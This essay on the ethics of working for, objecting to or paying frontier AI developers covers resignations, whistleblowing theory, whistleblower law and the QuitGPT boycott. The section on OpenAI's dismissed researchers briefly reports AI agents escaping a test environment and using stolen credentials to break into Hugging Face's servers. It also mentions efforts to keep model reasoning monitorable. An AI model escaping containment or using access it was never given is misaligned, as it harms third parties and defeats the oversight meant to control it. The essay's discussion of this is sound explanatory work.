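The careful company has not lowered the overall risk. If its entry had raised the careless developer's risk to only 14%, the overall risk would have fallen to 10%. So even someone who is sure that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals needs to know how much Anthropic makes those rivals hurry.

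The third difference is that George knows who will replace him, while an engineer considering a job at a developer usually doesn't. However, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. Her replacement would therefore probably be worse at the work. That is a loss if the work is safety research, but an improvement if it is making a dangerous model more capable. It is an improvement even if the replacement is also less scrupulous, unless his job lets him decide how carefully the company uses the model.

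George also has a better excuse for accepting than most AI researchers do. His family needs the money and he has no other offer, whereas someone Anthropic wants to hire can usually find well-paid work elsewhere.

### Five kinds of job

80,000 Hours last revised its advice substantially in August 2024. It thinks most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, and its rule of thumb is to avoid work where that is a primary effect. But it also thinks some jobs there are among the best ways to reduce the risk. If a developer is wrongly endangering the public, the main kinds of work compare roughly as follows:

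| Work | How it adds to the danger | How it may reduce the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training more capable models | Directly, and most of all when it makes models larger | Only if this developer is much safer than its rivals |
| Safety research | Makes models more useful and easier to release | Finds dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it |
| Security | Protects the company's lead | Stops thieves from taking a model |
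| Policy | Can make a reckless plan look responsible | Can set conditions that delay a release |
| Support work | Helps the company run and grow | Usually very little |

The case against staying is strongest for people who train more capable models. Engineers who adapt a finished model for customers contribute less directly to the next one, according to 80,000 Hours, although good products bring in money for more training.

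Security work is easier to defend. If George's laboratory had offered him a job guarding its existing stocks, he could have taken it without advancing the research, and a theft would have helped nobody he cared about. A stolen model could likewise end up with people who have no safeguards. But the security engineer also protects her employer's commercial advantage, so she can't say her work has no effect on the race.

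The value of policy work depends heavily on whether the company keeps its promises. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied the development of more capable models to safety measures, with influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, a large effect for a small number of people. But The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in the policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. An employee who had stayed because of that commitment would have had good reason to reconsider.

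"Support work" covers very different jobs. A cook helps the company only as a cook would help any employer, and the company could quickly find another. A finance specialist who arranges billions of dollars for computing may speed up the next model more than many researchers do. Asking how closely a job ties someone to the group's goal, as Lawson does, distinguishes these two better than asking whether they can write code.

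### Does safety research speed up the race?

Critics of working at frontier developers, even on safety, argue that the companies put safety research to commercial use. They most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the sales attracted investment in larger models. On this view, a safety researcher may contribute more to the next model release than she realises, and her presence helps the company claim publicly that it has the danger under control.

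80,000 Hours accepts that this method has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. One reason is that other developers can use the results. If somebody is going to build these systems, a method for detecting deception will be useful whoever builds them. Researchers at a developer can also test such methods on stronger models, and with more computing power, than they could elsewhere.

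Both arguments can be right about the same discovery. Suppose each release by a developer carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and it makes one release a year. A new safety method halves the risk, but also makes the company confident enough to release two models a year. Its annual risk is then:

$$1 - 0.995^2 \approx 1\%$$

The faster schedule has cancelled the whole improvement. But if four rivals, each with the same 1% risk, adopt the method without speeding up, their risks fall to 0.5% each, and the total for all five companies falls from about 5% a year to about 3%. The discovery was worth making because the researcher's employer let her publish it.

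A safety researcher therefore has good reason to ask, before accepting a job, whether she may publish results that help competitors or embarrass the company. If she may not, the argument that her work helps whoever builds the systems is much weaker. She should also ask what happens when a model does badly on her tests. Research that never delays a release may still improve the next model, but it gives the company no reason to slow down.

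Like the doctors in Goma, she might be contributing to a wrong and still be right to stay. But she has more alternatives than they had, since government institutes, universities and non-profit groups now also do safety research. Those places usually have less access to the newest models, so the choice depends on how much her project needs that access.

### What a resignation changes

Leaving stops a person's future contributions unless she takes them to a rival. Turner observes that people who leave one leading AI developer often join another, usually for a large bonus. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Someone who leaves Anthropic to train models at OpenAI contributes to a different principal, and can defend the move only by showing that the new principal is better.

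After Coxon resigned, Anthropic kept whatever he had written and discovered, and his former colleagues could go on using it. On Kutz's account, he also remains morally connected to the models he helped build, much as the airmen did to the bombing of Dresden. He may therefore owe the public more than his resignation, such as explaining what he knows or helping to make existing systems safer.

A resignation can also carry a message, and people take it more seriously when the person resigning gives something up. Axios reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. That made it hard to accuse him of advertising the product. Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views of his post within two days, but complained that he hadn't answered the most important question, what anyone should do about the danger.

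The effect of this attention is hard to judge because other people were already raising the alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed legislation to bar superintelligent AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just warned that the world was unprepared for AI's rapid rise.

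Google's history suggests that resignations can have a slow effect. In 2018, after a petition and several resignations, the company gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Turner cites reporting from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered those protests. Google signed with the Pentagon anyway the next month. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs have left staff with less influence.

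Influence also depends on who leaves. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might change course to keep a few people it couldn't easily replace. His main hope was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean left in the summer of 2026, but the contract was already in force, and he hasn't publicly given it as his reason. A threat to resign is most useful before the company decides, because resigning afterwards mainly affects later decisions.

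People who leave also give up whatever influence they had inside. Hirschman warned that when the members who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. If every employee who worries about extinction resigned from Anthropic, the rest would presumably find it easier to release a risky model.

Turner replies that people who stay to have influence must show results. Hassabis has defended staying for this reason, yet Google's contract contained no binding concession to the employees who objected to it. Turner grants that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but doubts that influence which achieved so little in such a clear case will achieve more later. He also argues that when people publicly promise never to support autonomous weapons and then stay after a deal like this, their next promise is less believable.

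One failure doesn't prove that insiders are powerless. But 80,000 Hours, which is much friendlier to these jobs than Turner, also advises against taking one mainly to influence the company's culture or decisions. A safety researcher whose experiments are useful in themselves has a reason to stay even if managers ignore her advice, but an engineer who trains more capable models and stays only for his influence needs to be able to name something it has changed.

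### Shares and salaries

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI when he resigned from Anthropic. Keeping them gives OpenAI no new money, and since he criticised both companies, he was if anything risking a fall in the value of his shares. A former employee who keeps her shares no longer contributes through her work, but she profits if the company does well, which may affect what she says about it. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone with such a stake. She could sell the shares, or give the proceeds to people working on the danger, though neither would undo the work she received them for.

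Unvested shares affect people's judgement more, because employees lose them by leaving. Suppose a company grants an engineer $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $3 million. Even if she has decided to leave eventually, each month she waits earns her about $83,000 in shares, so she has a reason to keep putting it off until they have all vested. Companies can also offer more when someone threatens to leave. Turner preferred to rely on one very senior person because he feared that Google could break up a larger group by offering a few members $15 million each to stay.

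People who stay aren't wrong just because they are paid. Hubinger's reasons may be good even though Anthropic pays him, and someone who leaves after all her shares have vested may only have waited until she could afford to act on her principles. But a high salary, admiring colleagues and a sense of importance all bias a person's judgement towards staying, and most people overestimate their ability to resist this.

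An employee can take some fairly simple precautions. She can live on much less than she earns, so that she could afford to leave, and keep close friends who don't work in AI. Before she starts, she can also write down what would make her resign and give a copy to someone who has no shares in the company.

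## OpenAI's dismissed researchers: objecting and whistleblowing

Jacob Coxon warned the public as he left Anthropic, but people who want to object and keep their jobs need to know what they may say, and to whom. About three weeks after he resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say that they followed the rules as they understood them, and that their former colleagues no longer know what the rules are.

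### The dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni worked on the investigation too. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

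OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The researchers are more specific. On 8 October they published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported his work. Wang had access to an executive's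 email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access but it failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site that reported in September on concerns about how well anyone could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

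OpenAI replied the next day that an internal inquiry had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

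The two sides therefore disagree about what the researchers did as well as why OpenAI dismissed them. Nobody can check an accusation without particulars, and the accused can't answer it, though a company can have decent reasons not to publish a personnel file, especially one that involves an executive's email. The researchers also have reputations to protect, so their account is most credible where OpenAI could easily disprove it, as with Wang's request to IT, which should have left a record.

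The dismissed researchers don't present themselves as whistleblowers. A whistleblower reveals an organisation's wrongdoing without its permission, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they had permission for their conversations and Wang says she made a mistake. Calling them whistleblowers, even admiringly, would concede part of OpenAI's case, which is that they took information outside approved channels.

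### When nobody knows where the line is

Even if OpenAI is right about all three, its silence about the details affects everyone who stayed. Suppose an engineer with $3 million of unvested shares thinks a test result is misleading and wants to ask an outside evaluator about it. If the rules clearly allow this, the question costs her nothing. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will later call it a breach of trust, the expected cost is:

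$$0.05 \times \$3{,}000{,}000 = \$150{,}000$$

Few people would risk that much to ask a question. Under a clear ban, she would at least know to find another route, while an unclear rule also deters conversations that the company would have allowed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes a similar dispute in 2024, over the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which was normal practice at the time. Korbak and Balesni's defence is much the same. OpenAI had two and a half years between the cases to write down which outsiders its safety staff may consult, what they may share and who must approve it.

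The three researchers asked for rules of this kind. They also urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They feared the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

That didn't happen. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and is glad the programme exists, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

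### Asking for brakes

Wang had also helped to shape *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest collective statement by AI employees so far. According to the open letter, she coined the term "pacing", which the statement made popular in July. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 the next day. The three researchers say 394 signatories were from OpenAI.

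The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

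The title of ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the text the signatories endorsed, which asked for a way to slow down if it proves necessary. This more limited request helps to explain why Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed alongside other staff.

Some of what the signatories wanted began to happen in the autumn, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access, and any agreement on pace would need outsiders to check that companies complied. By September, three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to sources close to those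 talks, Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. If they were right, that resignation may have influenced the senators more than a thousand employees who stayed did. None of this amounts to the international effort the signatories requested.

### Does signing make anyone less complicit?

Suppose a developer is wrongly endangering the public, and an engineer who trains its models signs the letter and then goes back to work. On Kutz's account, signing changes her complicity very little, because she still intends to do her part in building the model, just as the navigator who hoped for cloud over Dresden still plotted the course. Lepora and Goodin would say she contributes as much as before. Her signature even makes it harder for her to plead ignorance, though it only reveals what she already knew.

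The engineer has a better defence than this. She can say that she would welcome a limit on all developers, but that until there is one, her refusal would only help a rival. A motorist can likewise vote for a fuel tax and go on driving, because he supports a rule for everyone and knows that the air will be no cleaner if he alone stops. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that slowing down would buy much-needed time, but that no actor is willing to stop alone.

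This works much better for an ordinary engineer than for Amodei, who can decide how fast a leading company moves and what it lobbies for. He can start on the tools without waiting for the US government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly for this reason, writing that he wanted companies to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

Signing is still worth doing. If the letter lowered the chance of human extinction by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, or about seven for each signatory, and signing takes only a few minutes and perhaps an awkward conversation with a manager. But signing is separate from her work, which adds as much to the danger as it did before she signed.

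An engineer's signature would reduce her complicity more if it committed her to something. The July signatories made no threat, whereas the aid organisations in Goma threatened to withdraw when they called their workers unwilling accomplices, though most were slow to leave. An engineer who signs could also promise, for instance, to object publicly if her employer lobbies against a law that would create the tools she asked for.

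### Preventing harm or ending one's part in it

Going public with inside information is a more drastic form of voice. Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before it releases any model. An engineer who helped train its newest model discovers that the company skipped one of the tests and published a safety report implying that it had run them all. Her manager tells her to drop it.

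The philosopher Richard De George developed the standard theory of when someone in her position should speak out, partly in response to Ford's Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he sets five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
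3. If that achieved nothing, she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

If the first three hold, she may go public. She has a duty to do so only if all five hold.

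Michael Davis thought this theory misdescribed most whistleblowers. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) notes that they often reveal wrongs that threaten nobody's life, seldom prevent the harm, and suffer heavily for speaking out, which is odd if their duty is simply to help strangers. His alternative, the complicity theory, applies to a voluntary member of a legitimate organisation who learns something through her work there. She must reveal it if she justifiably and correctly believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. She has to speak because otherwise she would be taking part, so it can be fair to expect sacrifices from her that a bystander could refuse.

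Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly argued against the launch the night before the shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He then gave evidence to the presidential commission that contradicted his managers' account. Testifying could not save the crew, but Davis thinks Boisjoly had to do it because his silence would have helped the company mislead the inquiry.

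The engineer with the skipped test may not meet even De George's first condition, which is that the product is dangerous. Her documents may prove that the company skipped a test, but they don't prove that the model will hurt anyone, and experts disagree about whether it will. She should certainly take the matter to the board. But if the model is already on sale and she expects that publicity wouldn't change what the company does, she has no duty on De George's account to go further.

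Davis can reach a firmer verdict without settling how dangerous the model is. Misleading the public about safety is plausibly a serious wrong in itself, and she helped make the product that the false report is helping sell. If she can't get the company to correct the report, she must reveal what she knows, even if she expects nobody to act on it.

The verdicts reverse for an accountant at the same company who happens to find conclusive proof that the model is about to cause a disaster. De George says he must go public if he has tried the internal channels and disclosure would stop the release. Under Davis's theory, he has no such duty if his work is unrelated to the model.

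### Objections to Davis

The accountant's case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only complicity can create a duty to blow the whistle. Someone who can prevent a disaster by sending one email should surely send it, however innocent his own work has been. Davis can reply that people have other duties, including a duty to rescue, and that his theory describes only the duty that comes from taking part. That is a fair reply, but it means that preventing harm can also be a reason to blow the whistle.

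David Kline made a related objection in *On Complicity Theory* (2006). Governments protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. He thought the obvious reason was that the public needs the information, and that it would be strange to pass such laws just to clear employees' consciences. Kline also thought Davis had misread cases like *Challenger*. Boisjoly couldn't save the crew, but an honest account of the rockets' faults could protect later crews.

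If all that matters is to stop contributing, resigning quietly seems to be enough for a clerk. It is a less persuasive option for the engineer who trained the model, because her past work will continue to contribute after she leaves, as the company goes on selling the model with a false safety report.

Finally, Davis requires that the whistleblower's beliefs be true. An engineer who thinks that training the next model is itself an unjustified risk may never find out whether she had a duty to speak, because whether she is right depends on the probabilities that Hubinger and LeCun dispute. But she can check whether the company ran a test, so Davis's theory is much more useful for broken promises and false statements than for general alarm about AI.

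The theories work best together. De George's conditions are a sensible guide to whether a disclosure will do enough good to justify the damage. Davis explains why the engineer has to bear more of the burden than the accountant does.

### What the law protects

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because these cover illegal conduct and many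 of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Legislators have filled part of this gap since then:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | In force since January 2026 |
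| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders and suppliers' workers | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees, and contractors in the version attached to a defence bill | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

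In California, whether breaking a safety promise is illegal depends largely on where the company made it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the skipped test was part of that framework, the company has probably broken the law, and an older California statute protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. If the promise appeared only in a chief executive's post, like Altman's pledge about evaluators, breaking it may be legal.

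The engineer would then have to rely on the part of SB 53 that covers danger, which may not protect her at all because her job is training models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The danger must also meet a high threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might not have expected harm on that scale.

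The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so some conduct that is dangerous but legal in the United States is illegal in Europe. The EU's Whistleblower Directive even protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the Directive works through the national laws of EU members, so an engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office but can't count on European law to protect her job.

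The American proposal would help her most because it covers dangers that break no law and sets no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal, though they think it leaves significant gaps. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state rules on AI, which might include California's protections, depending on the final wording.

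A right to report gives employees little protection if their employer can claim to have fired them for another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 and the EU Directive both address this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee has made an initial case that her employer punished her for a protected report, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds.

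That might not have helped Korbak. These laws mainly protect reports to officials or people inside the company, and METR is neither. Safety staff who work with private evaluators still depend on their employer's own rules, so it is very important that the employer put them in writing.

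## The ChatGPT boycott: paying customers

In early February 2026 a group of American activists began asking ChatGPT subscribers to cancel, in a campaign called QuitGPT. Subscribers can cancel in a minute and lose only the product, while an OpenAI employee who objects to the company's conduct may lose her job and shares.

### The campaign

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc, a fund that supports Donald Trump. QuitGPT said it would stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

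The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. On the 27th, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified network. By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). The organisers also began demanding that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

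Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign's site claimed in June that four million people had "taken action". The total was based on website signatures, social media shares and app data, so it could include someone who shared a post but kept paying for ChatGPT.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit Psst.org, the organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify this. At $240 a year each, those subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year. The organisers also say the cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares weren't publicly traded, so nobody could have observed such a fall. They probably calculated the figure by multiplying the lost revenue by about 31.

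### What the app data show

The best measurements cover only a few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day on 28 February and averaged three times the previous month's level over four days. But deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than a week before.

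American downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card data showing that the number of consumers paying for Claude rose 75% between January and June. The boycott does not account for all of this growth. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also mentions new products and viral marketing, and dates the steepest growth to late January and February, mostly before OpenAI's deal.

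OpenAI kept growing too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts its annualised revenue in late 2025 at over $20 billion. That figure was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal.

### Switching and the risk of catastrophe

In February, QuitGPT's site listed its main reasons for the boycott as political donations, immigration enforcement, users' delusions and emotional dependence, advertising, the environment and OpenAI's abandoned non-profit mission. Catastrophic risk was not among them, though the site mentioned that employees had left over their leaders' "recklessness". The March statement's warning about "lethal AI" referred to weapons. The organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement" and recommend Claude, Google's Gemini and some smaller services as alternatives.

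Switching to Claude makes sense for someone who objects to the Pentagon deal, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. For someone who fears extinction, switching moves $240 from one frontier developer to another. If a dollar paid to Anthropic added 80% as much danger as a dollar paid to OpenAI, switching would remove a fifth of the customer's contribution to that danger, while cancelling without a replacement would remove all of it. Switching can also show developers that restraint attracts customers, but these customers were rewarding restraint on weapons and surveillance, so Anthropic could keep them however fast it trained its next model.

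The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a boycott that fits the danger better. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) calls on the public to boycott the whole technology until developers can make it trustworthy. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he fears engineered pathogens, wars and attacks on critical infrastructure.

His boycott is much harder to join. QuitGPT's organisers quote the historian Rutger Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. Replacing one chatbot with another is narrow and easy, unlike giving up all of them. So the boycott that most people are willing to join leaves most of the money with frontier developers.

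### What $240 is to OpenAI

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $240 about every 0.15 seconds. A company that spends $100 million a year with it matters far more:

| Customer | Yearly payment | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One subscriber | $240 | 1 part in 208 million |
| 200,000 subscribers | $48 million | About 0.1% |
| One large company | $100 million | 0.2% |

Even a very large boycott by ordinary users would cost OpenAI little, because most of them don't pay. The Algorithmic Bridge estimates that if ten million people left, about 500,000 of them would be subscribers, and OpenAI would lose roughly $10 million a month.

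OpenAI is very unlikely to train a model differently because it lost one subscriber's $240. A subscriber can therefore say, like the bomber crews over Dresden, that the result would be the same without her. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that people who say this about their purchases have usually miscalculated the effect.

### Chickens and T-shirts

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but every 25th one prompts him to order another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A shopper doesn't know whether hers will be the one. The number of extra chickens she should expect to cause is:

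$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

With crates of 1,000, the chance would be smaller and the effect larger, so the expected effect would still be one chicken. Kagan then corrects the example, since even the 50th buyer makes no difference if the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day. Without her, the next customer would have triggered the second crate. If he sells exactly 50, every buyer makes a difference, because any one of them could have prevented that crate by not buying. The shopper still has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when sales are an exact multiple of 25.

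Applied to AI, this reasoning gives alarming results. Suppose a year of OpenAI's work carries a 0.1% risk of killing all eight billion people, and that the risk rises and falls in proportion to its revenue. That is eight million expected deaths, spread over 208 million payments of $240:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{6}}{208 \times 10^{6}} \approx 0.04$$

Every 26 subscriptions would then account for one expected death. The good that the models do would have to be weighed against these deaths, but few people would think a chatbot worth them. Much therefore depends on whether one payment has the average effect.

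Mark Budolfson thinks one purchase usually doesn't cause one extra unit of production on average. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. For one purchase to cause one extra T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the sale that takes him past 18,000. Given his sales history, the chance is far smaller.

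Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops throw away or sell off some meat every week, and wholesalers and farmers have slack too. The buffers needn't be large if they are reliable. Kagan's 1 in 25 chance is right only for a shopper who knows nothing about how close the shop is to its next order.

Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's, replied in 2020 that such attacks fail. One possible answer is that sellers set their buffers based on past sales. If Richard's sales fell to 12,000, he would presumably stop printing 20,000, even if he took some time to notice. Separately, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that we should ask how many willing people it would take to get past the buffer. If all the willing people together couldn't do it, the group has no more reason to act than each member has, and nobody lets the others down by staying out.

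Buying a ChatGPT subscription differs from buying a chicken because no wholesaler stands between the customer and the company. When a customer cancels, OpenAI's revenue falls by almost exactly what she was paying. There is still a buffer between revenue and training. OpenAI commits to computing capacity years in advance and investors cover its losses, so its plans could easily absorb a shortfall of $48 million. But investors value a company partly on its revenue, so lost subscriptions might also reduce how much they are willing to invest.

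One cancellation therefore probably has an effect well below the average, but no good reason exists to put it at exactly zero. Even if it were a hundredth of the average, the example above would still give one expected death for every 2,600 subscriptions. Someone who thinks the risk is that high can't dismiss her payment only because it is small.

### Does a buyer take part?

In *Featured Philosop-her*, Julia Driver (2014) imagines Rebecca, who hates sweatshops but buys a sweatshop blouse from a company too large to notice the sale. Rebecca cares about the workers, adds nothing to their suffering and doesn't intend to be part of their exploitation, but Driver still considers her complicit. Driver suggests that people need to consider how others could reasonably interpret their actions, as well as what they themselves mean by them.

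This explains why buying the blouse seems worse than Rebecca's reasoning allows, but it makes complicity depend on the audience. In January 2026 few people would have read anything into a ChatGPT subscription, but by March some would have taken it as indifference to the Pentagon deal. It would be odd if a campaign could make people complicit simply by becoming famous. According to Katz's *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (2023), Driver later added the condition that the act must be of a kind that can causally contribute to such a harm, even if it has no effect this time.

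Adrienne Martin (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, sets out the view that someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken joins a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand. On this view, the group does make a difference, and its members share responsibility for it.

Katz objects that shoppers rarely have one another in mind. His example is Carla, who goes to a huge retailer and buys a dress made by enslaved children. She wants a dress and is not trying to help the company profit or to keep demand up. On Kutz's account she has no participatory intention, and neither does a subscriber who wants help with a report. The people who left ChatGPT in protest fit Kutz's account much better, since they were deliberately doing their part in a joint action.

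Katz argues that Carla is complicit anyway, because she contributes. Suppose 10,000 buyers would be enough to keep the retailer selling these dresses, and a million people buy them. Her payment is still among the causes of what the retailer does, just as one crew's bombs were among the causes of the destruction of Dresden. That satisfies Lepora and Goodin's definition. But her contribution is so small that Katz doesn't think complicity usually makes such purchases wrong, all things considered. A subscriber to a developer that is wrongly endangering the public is in the same position. She needs a justification for subscribing, but a fairly modest one may be enough.

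### Free users, subscribers and builders

Driver mentions vegetarians who will eat a spare chicken dinner on a plane if the airline would otherwise throw it away. A free user of ChatGPT is less clearly innocent than they are, even though she pays nothing and costs OpenAI money. OpenAI runs its machines to answer her, and large user numbers help it attract investors. If it shows her advertisements, she also brings in revenue. Someone who cancels a subscription but keeps using the free version therefore still contributes, though less than before.

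A subscriber adds less to OpenAI's funds than she pays, because OpenAI pays for the computing that answers her questions. If she pays $240 and uses $150 worth of computing, $90 is left for everything else, including training. A very heavy user may cost OpenAI more than she pays.

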